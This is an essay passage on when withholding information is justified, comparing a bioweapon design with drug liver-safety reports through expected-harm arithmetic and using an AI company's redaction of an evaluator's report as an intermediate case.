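One person could do enormous harm with a working design for a biological weapon, and nobody can take the design back once it is out. But checking the curator's decision to withhold it doesn't require showing it to everyone. A few specialists can confirm that the design is what the curator claims, and telling the public that the curator has withheld forty such designs reveals very little.

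Suppose that publishing such a design would lead to 1,000 deaths on average. If ten inspectors each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, letting them see it would lead to about one death a year on average. That risk could be worth taking to find out whether the curator is hiding other things under the same label. Publishing the design would lead to a thousand times as many deaths and add little to what the inspectors could establish.

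Publishing the liver reports is different from publishing a weapon design. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing the reports would lead to 20 deaths if the drug is safe, because frightened patients would give up a useful treatment, and would save 600 lives if the drug is harmful. At a 5 per cent chance that the drug is harmful, publication would save 30 lives on average and lose 19. It is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 3 per cent. People can also reduce the harm from a scare by publishing a clear explanation or giving doctors time to call their patients. They have no comparable way to make a published weapon design harmless.

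Many cases fall between these two. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that his company's redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for building AI faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but they support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one contributed. A manufacturer that had captured the curator could likewise call the liver reports dangerous to release when they were only bad for sales, so inspectors would have to check the reason given for withholding information as well as the information itself.

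People can also test whether confusing or upsetting truths are really dangerous. The curator predicts that patients who read the liver reports will stop taking the drug. An outside body could publish the reports, with an explanation, in ten randomly chosen towns and compare how many patients stopped there and elsewhere. If few additional patients stopped, the curator would no longer have that reason to withhold the reports, and doctors in those towns would already be reading them.
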